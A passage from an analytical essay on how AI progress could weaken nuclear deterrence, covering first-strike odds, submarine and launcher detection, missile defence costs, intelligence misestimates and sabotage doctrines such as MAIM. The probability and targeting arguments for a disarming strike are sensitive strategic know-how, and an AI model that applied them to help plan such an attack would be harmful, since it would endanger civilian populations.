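To have a 99% chance of destroying all 300 warheads, the rising state would need to be 99.997% sure of destroying each one.

Real failures would often be correlated. If the 300 warheads were on five submarines, with 60 on each, and the rising state had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, the average number of surviving warheads would still be three. But the chance that none survived would be 95%, and any failure would leave at least 60 warheads. Correlation can also hurt the attacker. If there is a 10% chance that the threatened state's decoys have fooled the software that picks the targets, the chance of complete success can't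 exceed 90%, however accurate the missiles are.

How many surviving nuclear weapons an attacker could accept is a political question, and experts disagree about it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described two views in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. US policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

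The four-case test assumed that the loss from a nuclear war would be five times the value of everything in dispute. An attack that was 99.9% effective against each of 300 warheads would carry a 26% chance of retaliation. If any retaliation counted as a full nuclear war, the expected loss would be about 1.3 times the value in dispute. Retaliation with one warhead would do less harm than a full nuclear war, but an attacker would need an extraordinary reason to accept even that.

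The threatened state would have cause for alarm long before the rising state could strike safely. If a first strike had a 99% chance of destroying each of the threatened state's 300 warheads, the rising state would still face a 95% chance of retaliation and should hold back. But the threatened state could expect only three warheads to survive, and its leaders couldn't count on even those.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

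In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons stay in known places, with missiles in silos, bombers on airfields, and many submarines in port. Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks, but usually keep them in garrison. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind, because the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. In a crisis, the defender would send out more submarines and disperse its trucks.

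Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale also suggests that satellites could use lasers to find submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and that underwater drones could then follow them.

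The defender could respond with quieter submarines, jamming, or decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Winter-Levy also notes, however, that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. A defender that is slow to adapt can be vulnerable for years. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could lose everything it hoped to gain.

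AI may help sooner with finding mobile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software could use them to narrow the area an attacker would have to search or bomb. Like codebreaking, this would need little new hardware, so a rival might not notice the improvement.

However, the countermeasures are cheap. Even without AI as good as the attacker's, a defender can hang nets over roads, build tunnels and decoy trucks, or make its launchers drive faster. Moving under cloud or at night would be less useful against a large constellation of radar satellites, which can image the ground in both conditions. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028, according to Pimpale.

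### Destroying silos before the missiles leave

Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, because the attacker needs an almost direct hit. Pimpale describes a 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that identified 799 fixed targets in Russia and allotted 2,890 warheads to destroy them. Better guidance would allow an attacker to use fewer and much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks the smaller warheads could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then feel less moral restraint about attacking.

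A defender can save its silo-based missiles by launching on warning, which means firing them after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warheads land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in about 10 minutes. Lieber and Press estimated that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the warning and respond.

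An attacker might therefore win this race without AI, and Pimpale considers this the part of a first strike that depends least on it. AI could still find software flaws that let an attacker confuse warning systems or delay launch orders. But the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and would have to rely on a model built from incomplete knowledge of secret systems. Defenders can also disconnect their systems from outside networks, bury cables and keep several independent ways to send an order.

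Cutting off a country's leaders may only delay its nuclear retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines each carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has a Cold War system called Perimeter, which Pimpale says can pass the launch decision to officers in a bunker.

Official policies leave an attacker uncertain about how a defender would respond. Russia's 2024 policy allows it to respond with nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that a massive air or missile attack has crossed its border. A Chinese military document describes launching after confirming an enemy launch but before the warheads explode. Pimpale thinks the United States would probably wait for a confirmed explosion before firing its land-based missiles. Launching on warning lets a country fire its silo-based missiles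 before they are destroyed, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. If an attack destroys each of 300 warheads with 99% probability, and defences stop 90% of the survivors, only one warhead in 1,000 gets through on average. The chance that none gets through is 74%, compared with 5% without defences. Defences that a full-scale attack would easily overwhelm could therefore still endanger a rival if their owner struck first.

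The United States has 44 interceptors for defending against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55%. Against three surviving warheads, it could fire at least 14 interceptors at each one and would almost certainly stop them all, provided the interceptors failed independently. If each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, the interceptors would have to cover 30 objects, and the chance of stopping all three warheads would fall to about 29%. AI might get better at telling decoys from warheads, but it would have to learn from the rival's missile tests, which the rival could hide or manipulate.

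President Trump ordered plans for a much larger American system, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. The Pentagon wants a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the full system by 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion. In November Senate appropriators objected to how the Pentagon wanted to fund it and asked for an independent estimate.

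Golden Dome's first priority is to stop a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", Guetlein said in a speech reported in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on a country's leaders. But the 2026 US defence strategy has the wider aim of defeating "large missile barrages", according to SpaceWar, and Russian or Chinese planners would probably prepare for that.

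The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a layer of interceptors in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes these as satellites that would ram missiles whose engines were still burning. Twelve companies passed the first ground tests in 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the 7,800 satellites in CBO's design could stop up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. That layer alone would cost $743 billion, and a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would still overwhelm the system.

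### Whether AI could reverse the costs

Attackers have usually been able to outbuild missile defences because missiles cost less to add than interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence must spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends on missiles. If AI-assisted research cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defence would spend only ten cents. Stopping 1,000 new missiles would then cost $100 million instead of $10 billion.

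The example assumes one interceptor per missile. With interceptors at $100,000 each, the defence loses its cost advantage once it needs more than ten per missile. If each missile carried one warhead and three cheap decoys, and the defence fired four interceptors at every object, it would need 16 per missile, costing $1.6 million.

Interceptors in orbit are even less favourable, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile is launched. CBO's design has 780 satellites for each missile it can stop. Even at $100,000 apiece, the satellites would cost $78 million per missile stopped. Pimpale's reversal is therefore more plausible for ground-based interceptors, which can be placed near the sites they protect.

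A state planning a first strike would only have to stop the missiles that survived it, though. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If each satellite carried one and CBO's ratio held at that scale, they could stop about 130 missiles launched together, far more than a successful first strike would leave.

Pimpale thinks a superpower could afford such a constellation. CBO's satellites would cost $22 million each and last five years, so keeping 100,000 of them in orbit would cost $440 billion a year. A tenfold cost reduction would cut this to $44 billion, about half of what Trump requested for missile defence in 2027. But judging by the rocket companies' accounts, making research and administration ten times cheaper would cut total costs by only 45–63%, to $163–242 billion a year. The plan therefore depends on AI making manufacturing and components much cheaper too.

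### Would deterrence hold?

Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could undermine deterrence by the mid-2030s. The leading state could work on submarine detection, missile defence and accurate weapons at the same time, and its AI would help it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce new ones. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt this. The leader might not have to attack, since it could reveal what it had built and hope its rival would give in, but this would also show the rival what to counter.

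Fearon thinks neither a reliable first strike nor a near-perfect defence is likely, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the whole plan would have a 37% chance of working. No government could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system, with no real tests to learn from, could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of success.

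He also points out that a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop. A state that feared better defences could also use weapons that change course unpredictably.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing, in Fearon's summary, that a first strike requires combining so many incomplete observations that the problem may be beyond any computer. AI could also help the defender deceive the attacker. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine faked media, false signals and radar deception.

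Winter-Levy isn't sure he would call the problem impossible for a computer. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. But an approximate answer is less useful here than in most tasks, because missing one submarine could mean losing several cities.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because defenders have many options and the attacker needs near certainty, but they expect preserving it to be expensive and dangerous. Launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash. Giving junior commanders the authority to launch weapons in case the government loses contact with them makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib warn that some states might adopt systems that launch automatically. Horowitz (2026) suggests that nuclear states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to use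 AI in ways that speed up escalation.

Fast AI progress could still create a dangerous gap. Suppose the rising state needs two years to build a satellite network that can find its rival's submarines, and the rival needs five years to build quieter ones. The submarines would be exposed for three years unless decoys or new patrol areas protected them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion, but they expect military testing and political caution to slow the attacker too.

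The case for deterrence is strongest when the defender has a large, varied arsenal and several years of warning. Pimpale's scenario requires several difficult programmes to succeed at about the same time, so failure in any one could leave the defender enough weapons to retaliate. Even if all of them seemed to succeed, the testing problem would remain. It would deter a cautious attacker, but also prevent the defender from proving that its weapons were safe from attack.

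### Which arsenals are most exposed

Small nuclear arsenals are the easiest to destroy. Some scholars think China had no credible deterrent against the United States until about 2010, according to Pimpale, but its arsenal seems to be growing too large to remain among the most vulnerable. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2025, and could have 1,000 by 2030.

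A larger arsenal can still be vulnerable if it depends on one method of hiding. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten its whole deterrent. The United States also relies heavily on submarines to survive an attack, because it has no mobile launchers and its silos are in known places, though its submarines have direct access to two oceans. Russia and China have mobile launchers as well as submarines, so if they had time to disperse the launchers, an attacker would need two breakthroughs. Alliances also make disarming a country harder, since an attack on the United States might require disarming Britain and France too.

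Bombers on open airfields are vulnerable to much simpler weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web used drones to attack Russian air bases and hit aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly ten were beyond repair. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst comparing a $500 drone with a bomber worth tens of millions of dollars.

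Russia had long said that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but the warning did not deter Ukraine. Five days after the attack, Russia launched hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities and called it retaliation. It did not use nuclear weapons. Its silos and submarines were untouched, so it still had an overwhelming deterrent and little reason to fear that Ukraine was about to disarm it. The same attack by a powerful nuclear rival could look much more like the start of a disarming strike.

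Suppose the threatened state keeps 60 of its 300 warheads for bombers, 80 on mobile launchers, 100 in silos and 60 on a submarine at sea. A surprise drone attack that destroyed all the bombers, and all the mobile launchers in their garrisons, would leave 160 warheads, more than enough to deter an invasion. But the government would have lost nearly half its arsenal to cheap drones and might have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack on the silos was coming next.

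## Judging what the rival can see and what it will believe

The threatened state's government has to estimate how fast its rival's drone fleet will double and when the rival's next weapon will be ready. It relies on satellite pictures, intercepted messages, trade records and whatever the rival chooses to show, and it can overestimate or underestimate the rival's progress.

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the threatened state initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the rising state has a hidden programme. Its analysts would see signs of a real programme 90% of the time, but would also see similar signs 10% of the time if there were none. Once they see such signs, the chance of a real programme rises to about 32%. In the earlier calculation for hidden programmes, attacking had the higher expected value when that chance was above about 17%. The government might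 therefore attack on an alarm that is about twice as likely to be false as true.

If a second source with the same error rates found nothing, the chance would fall back to 5%. If it also raised the alarm, the chance would rise to 81%. These figures assume that the two sources are independent, which two reports based on the same satellite photographs would not be.

### What outsiders can count

A foreign government can learn quite a lot without a spy inside the programme.

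| What outsiders can see | What it helps them estimate | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, their power supply and chip purchases | How much computing a programme could use | How much of it goes to weapons research |
| Drone factories and imported parts | How many drones the state could build | How many it has armed and could launch |
| Weapons tests | Which weapons exist and roughly how they perform | How they would cope with jamming or a real defence |
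| Budgets, tenders and patents | What the military wants | Whether anyone has delivered it |
| Company statements and released AI models | Roughly what a country's AI can already do | What its unreleased models can do |

A military tender is evidence that a rival wants a capability, but not that it has it. A Reuters review of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it.

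A rival usually can't see the most important facts about an AI programme, such as its algorithms, its unreleased models and what its computers are doing. Suppose satellites show a data centre that holds 100,000 chips. Weapons research might use 10% of them or 90%, and better algorithms might let each chip do three times as much. The research effort could then equal that of anything from 10,000 to 270,000 chips running ordinary algorithms, and the building would look the same from above. Estimates of missile numbers have less room for error, because ten silos normally hold at most ten missiles.

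Even a state with access to the models could misjudge what they can do. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. They also point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks, so both sides could expect to win.

### Whether rivals can watch each other's progress

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This works only if each state knows when a rival's project becomes dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is much harder to know than the proposal assumes.

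Its main objection is that computing power, chips and data centres may be a poor guide to progress, because advances in algorithms, model architecture or the efficient use of data could matter as much. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and order sabotage. They might also fail to notice if a Chinese laboratory found a much better architecture.

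The article's best evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after developing it with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. But DeepSeek published the model, so the surprise ended as soon as outsiders could test it. A weapons laboratory would not publish its best model, so a rival might stay ignorant for much longer.

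AI Frontiers raises three further problems. Progress may be too fast for spies to report it in time. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models, often at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. And a spy monitoring a programme looks much like one stealing from it, so monitoring may itself raise tensions.

China may also know more about American AI than the United States knows about Chinese AI. The article describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state with strong counterintelligence. However, many Chinese companies release their models openly.

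The critique is most convincing for software and weaker for a drone build-up. Building 900,000 new drones would take motors, batteries, explosives and workers, and some of these would show up in trade records and satellite images. The threatened state might therefore count its rival's drones fairly well but badly misjudge the software that flies them. In the combat models, an error about software could change the result of a battle as much as a large error in the number of drones.

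### The Soviet bombers and missiles that never appeared

The United States greatly overestimated Soviet forces twice in the 1950s. At a 1955 air display in Moscow, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. American analysts thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft out of service, concluded that the Soviet Union might have 40. The ten were probably every Bison the Soviet Union had built, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

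The forecasts that followed were even further out:

| Soviet weapon | American forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bison and Bear heavy bombers | About 220 by mid-1957 | Probably 65–85 in May 1957 |
| All heavy bombers | About 800 by mid-1960 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, and about 100 Bears kept in service |
| Intercontinental missiles, US Air Force forecast of late 1957 | 500 in 1960 | Two deployed by the end of 1960 |
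| Intercontinental missiles, CIA forecast of early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960 | Two deployed by the end of 1960 |

The bomber forecasts come from the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), and the missile figures from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. New evidence corrected the bomber error fairly quickly. The 1957 estimate forecast 250–450 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers by 1959, and the 1958 estimate cut this to 100–150, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

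The error about missiles lasted longer. The Soviet Union did test the first intercontinental missile, in August 1957, and launched the first satellite that October. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. The United States always had at least as many intercontinental missiles deployed as the Soviet Union.

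Part of the error came from confusing what was possible with what was likely. Until January 1960, the Pentagon's forecasts to Congress showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared them with how many the United States planned to build. A government could easily make the same mistake with drones. Even if the claim that China could make a billion armed drones a year is true, it describes capacity, and a government that treated it as a forecast would greatly overstate the danger.

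Institutional interests also affected the estimates. In a 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, note that the most exaggerated figures came from the service most likely to gain from a large threat. They also think the services believed their own numbers, so removing dishonest analysts would not have fixed the exaggeration.

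Agreement between agencies did little to prevent error. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, gave a range of 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and every member of the US Intelligence Board thought more than 200 unlikely. The true number was far below 140.

To settle the question, the United States had to prove that the missiles were not there, which meant looking everywhere they might be. In August 1960, its first fully successful spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that September, four years after the first missile test, American estimates of Soviet missile numbers had fallen sharply.

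An equivalent search for a secret AI programme would be much harder, because a satellite that can rule out missile silos in a forest can't rule out a new algorithm in a data centre. The incentive to deceive may also be reversed. Khrushchev exaggerated to deter an attack, but AI Frontiers points out that a state that feared sabotage would have reason to understate its progress. A rival that expected this might not believe even honest reports of slow progress.

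The United States responded to the overestimates by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes rather than attacking. It could take this course because its own nuclear arsenal was growing.

### Underestimating a real threat

Governments can also underestimate a rival, as the United States did when it expected the first Soviet atomic bomb four years later than it came. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect, because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it.

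*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that early in a technology's life people often overestimate how well it works, and that later they may underestimate it. A rival that had watched several overhyped military AI projects fail might therefore ignore the first one that worked.

A government that recognized a rival's build-up late would have less time for any response except an attack. If the rising state needed 20 months to draw level, a government that dismissed the build-up for the first year would have only eight months to expand its factories, protect its air bases or negotiate. Complacency might have kept it from attacking early, but it might then panic and consider an attack because so little time was left.

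### How the major powers read each other

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and compared the number of publications on military AI with an estimate of how many there would have been without AlphaGo. AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase, and Xiao calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China.

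Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, writes that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of private companies "as an extension of state capabilities". Chinese researchers saw AlphaGo as a sign of American power, even though it had no direct military use and its developers at DeepMind worked in Britain. American AI companies do have ties to the state. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Some Chinese researchers, however, may have cited AlphaGo to win funding. Their publications show what they thought was worth writing, but are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believed.

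Chinese writing on the military balance mixes ambition with worry, and an American analyst who read only the ambitious claims would be misled. Yuan (2026) describes Chinese analysts who think whoever moves first with AI will gain an advantage, and who see a chance of "overtaking on a curve", meaning passing a leader when the technology changes direction. Defense One (2025) reported that DeepSeek had been celebrated for its potential military uses. But CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found defence experts describing serious obstacles to China's use of AI.

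Qi Haotian gives the most direct recent statement of the nuclear fear in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Qi writes that AI could help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces. If the weaker side doubted that its forces would survive, it could in theory face a "use it or lose it" dilemma. Qi also thinks each country fears falling behind and treats the other's new deployments as pressure to spend more.

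The collection grew out of talks with American experts, so its contributors had reason to stress shared dangers. The Chinese and American governments have shown some interest in discussing those dangers, and in May 2026 their leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

American statements give foreign planners reason to worry. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States will stay ahead of China. Yet his government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues see as a sign that it is not consistently racing. A Chinese official could find evidence in this record both for and against the view that the United States is racing.

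Russian leaders have long described AI in similarly sweeping terms. In 2017 President Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia's weapons plans are more informative. In 2018 Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. These plans suggest that Russia wants forces that could still strike if its other forces failed, but they are little evidence of how Moscow judges American AI research.

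### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The evidence on China's aims is mixed. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu contrasts China's policy of spreading AI through industry and government with an American focus on the most advanced models. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di likewise argues that China should win by supplying cheap, open-source AI to developing countries.

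Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors "almost entirely" created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of them probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from a race.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research organisation, disagrees, describing AGI as a top priority for the Chinese Communist Party and a way to close the gap with American companies. Beijing and several provinces have had AGI initiatives since 2020, and the foundation finds targets linked to AGI in the national "AI+" plan of August 2025.

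These accounts conflict less than they seem to. China could want AGI, and pay for research on it, without racing to reach superintelligence first. Lu's statement about the wording of national documents doesn't rule out local or secret programmes. The public evidence is stronger for a serious Chinese interest in AGI than for an all-out race for military dominance.

The policy that Lu describes could matter just as much for the balance of power. A country that put ordinary AI into all its factories might build drones much faster without ever reaching superintelligence. An American analyst who watched only for a Chinese superintelligence project could miss that shift. American fears could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

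### Telling fear from a budget request

A general who wants more money and a leader who fears for the state's survival may use the same words. Their actions, especially costly ones, are better evidence of their motives. Patell and Guest give the example of a government that mobilises troops in a crisis, which shows that it cares about the outcome because mobilising is expensive. The actions below would suggest real fear, though each could have another explanation.

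| What the government does | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Moves missile launchers out of their garrisons, or keeps more submarines at sea | An exercise, or preparation for its own attack |
| Plans to launch on warning, or lets junior commanders launch if they lose contact | A change it planned before the rival's programme began |
| Asks other powers how they would react if it attacked | A bluff that it expects the rival to hear about |
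| Orders its spies to look for signs of a surprise attack | An intelligence service seeking a larger role |
| Cuts popular weapons programmes to pay for protecting its nuclear forces | A dispute between parts of the military |

Planning to launch on warning is an especially strong sign that a government doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack, because it would otherwise have little reason to accept the added risk of an accidental war.

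Several questions help to identify rhetoric aimed at a budget:

- Does the speaker's own service or company gain if people believe the warning?
- Would the proposed purchase reduce the danger? An air force that warns about drones and asks for more bombers, but no shelters for them, may mainly want bombers.
- Does the warning describe what the rival could build, or what it probably will build?
- Do the people who could order an attack share the alarm?

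The last question would have helped a Soviet analyst in 1960. Senator John F. Kennedy, who was running for president, was warning voters that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles. President Eisenhower, who would have had to order any attack, was much less alarmed. An analyst who relied on campaign speeches would have overestimated how frightened the American government was.

A government that wants a larger budget may also be frightened, so a speaker who gains from a warning may still be right. Secret preparations are harder to dismiss, because a government can't bluff a rival or impress its own voters with something they never see. In 1969 Soviet officials made sure foreigners heard about a possible strike on China, which is one reason to suspect a bluff. The KGB's search for signs of a Western first strike in the 1980s was secret, so it is better evidence that Soviet leaders were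 afraid.

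## How fear could lead to sabotage, a preventive strike or nuclear use

A government that fears a rival's programme has several choices short of war. In the invented example, the threatened state expects the rising state's fleet to match its own in 20 months. In that time it could build more drones, steal the rising state's designs, sabotage its research, or bomb its data centres and factories. It could also start a wider war or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

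### Six possible responses

| Response | What it could achieve | When it stops being useful | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch up | Preserves the balance without an attack | When too little time remains to build factories | The rising state sees preparations for war and speeds up |
| Steal designs or AI models | Narrows a research lead cheaply | When the rival's lead is in production | The victim mistakes spying for preparation to attack |
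| Sabotage research | Delays the rival, perhaps without a clear culprit | Once the designs are finished | The victim retaliates, perhaps against the wrong state |
| Strike data centres or factories | Destroys equipment that takes time to replace | Once the rival has spread out its sites or built its force | The victim feels it must respond openly |
| Start a wider war | Could defeat the rising state while it is still weaker | Once the balance has shifted | The losing side turns to nuclear weapons |
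| Threaten or use nuclear weapons | Could force the rising state to stop | When the rising state doubts the threat | Nuclear retaliation |

The mildest responses need the most time. If the threatened state doubled its own fleet every year, the rising state would take 40 months to catch up instead of 20, but the threatened state would have to start almost immediately.

A state that can steal a rival's AI research may prefer not to attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, copy their research and then make better use of it. Attacking those companies would disrupt the work China hoped to copy. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the resulting dilemma for the leader, whose rivals may keep pace if they can steal its work but may use force if better security stops them.

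Sabotaging AI research can delay a weapon only while the AI still has work to do on it. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the drone programme in the earlier example takes 4.6 years, of which thinking takes only about seven months. Sabotage that doubled the length of this stage would delay the drone by about seven months. Once engineers had the finished design, damaging the AI would hardly delay that drone. So the more AI speeds up design, the less time a rival has to interfere.

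Attacks on factories have a related weakness, because they gain the least time against the fastest build-ups, which are also the most frightening. Suppose a strike destroys half of the rising state's drones and half of its factories, and what remains goes on doubling every six months. The threatened state gains six months, or 20 months if the strike destroys 90% of both. The same damage would gain twice as much time against a fleet that doubled once a year.

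Mueller points out that a state could not bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but it might hope to hide a cyberattack or sabotage. The attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage. Nuclear weapons probably do much to deter large attacks, but some attacks are too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, and neither side can be sure where that threshold lies. Threatening equal damage in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly see both AI programmes crippled.

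Nuclear threats can help a weaker state on issues it cares about enough, as in Fearon's auction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani gave Rodriguez the example of Russia, which can limit American pressure this way even though the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. A threat to start a nuclear war over a research programme would be harder to believe, because the rising state would not yet have attacked anyone.

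### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that tries to dominate others through superintelligence threatens their survival, whether it succeeds or loses control of its AI.
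2. Its rivals will therefore try to disable the project before it is finished.
3. They probably can, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.
4. A state that expects this has less reason to start such a project.

Interference could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its data centres by burying them. Buried data centres could take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the state valued.

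Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. MAIM's proponents believe states are already in this situation, but that governments need to manage it. They want rivals to agree on which actions are more serious than others, to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and to allow inspections. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for such agreements and do not expect it to last for decades.

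### Would the threat of sabotage work?

One objection is that the threshold for disrupting a project may be hard to apply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI conducts AI research fully autonomously. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that such a project would clearly justify disruption. But AI may take over research gradually. METR found that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, where people still direct the work. A rival would have to decide how much human involvement made a project acceptable, probably without being able to see how much there was.

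David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and although it is unclear how destructive the attack would have to be, states seem unwilling to find out. But everyone would notice the damage from such an attack, whereas a state might cross a threshold in AI research without its rivals knowing.

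A second objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing its project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) points out that a state that halts its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10 and success would be worth 50. If rivals have a 50% chance of stopping it, going ahead is still worth 15 on average (25 minus 10). Going ahead loses on average only if that chance is above 80%.

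Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop the project. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning and fortified its facilities, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja seem to concede much of the critics' worry here, because a rival that has already tried sabotage may have only more violent steps left.

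Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney argue that states could not rely on identifying an attacker or retaliating, as they can with nuclear weapons. Their reply is convincing on this point, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and a state may fear losing its project even if it would never learn who was responsible. But sabotage could still start a war if the victim blamed the wrong country.

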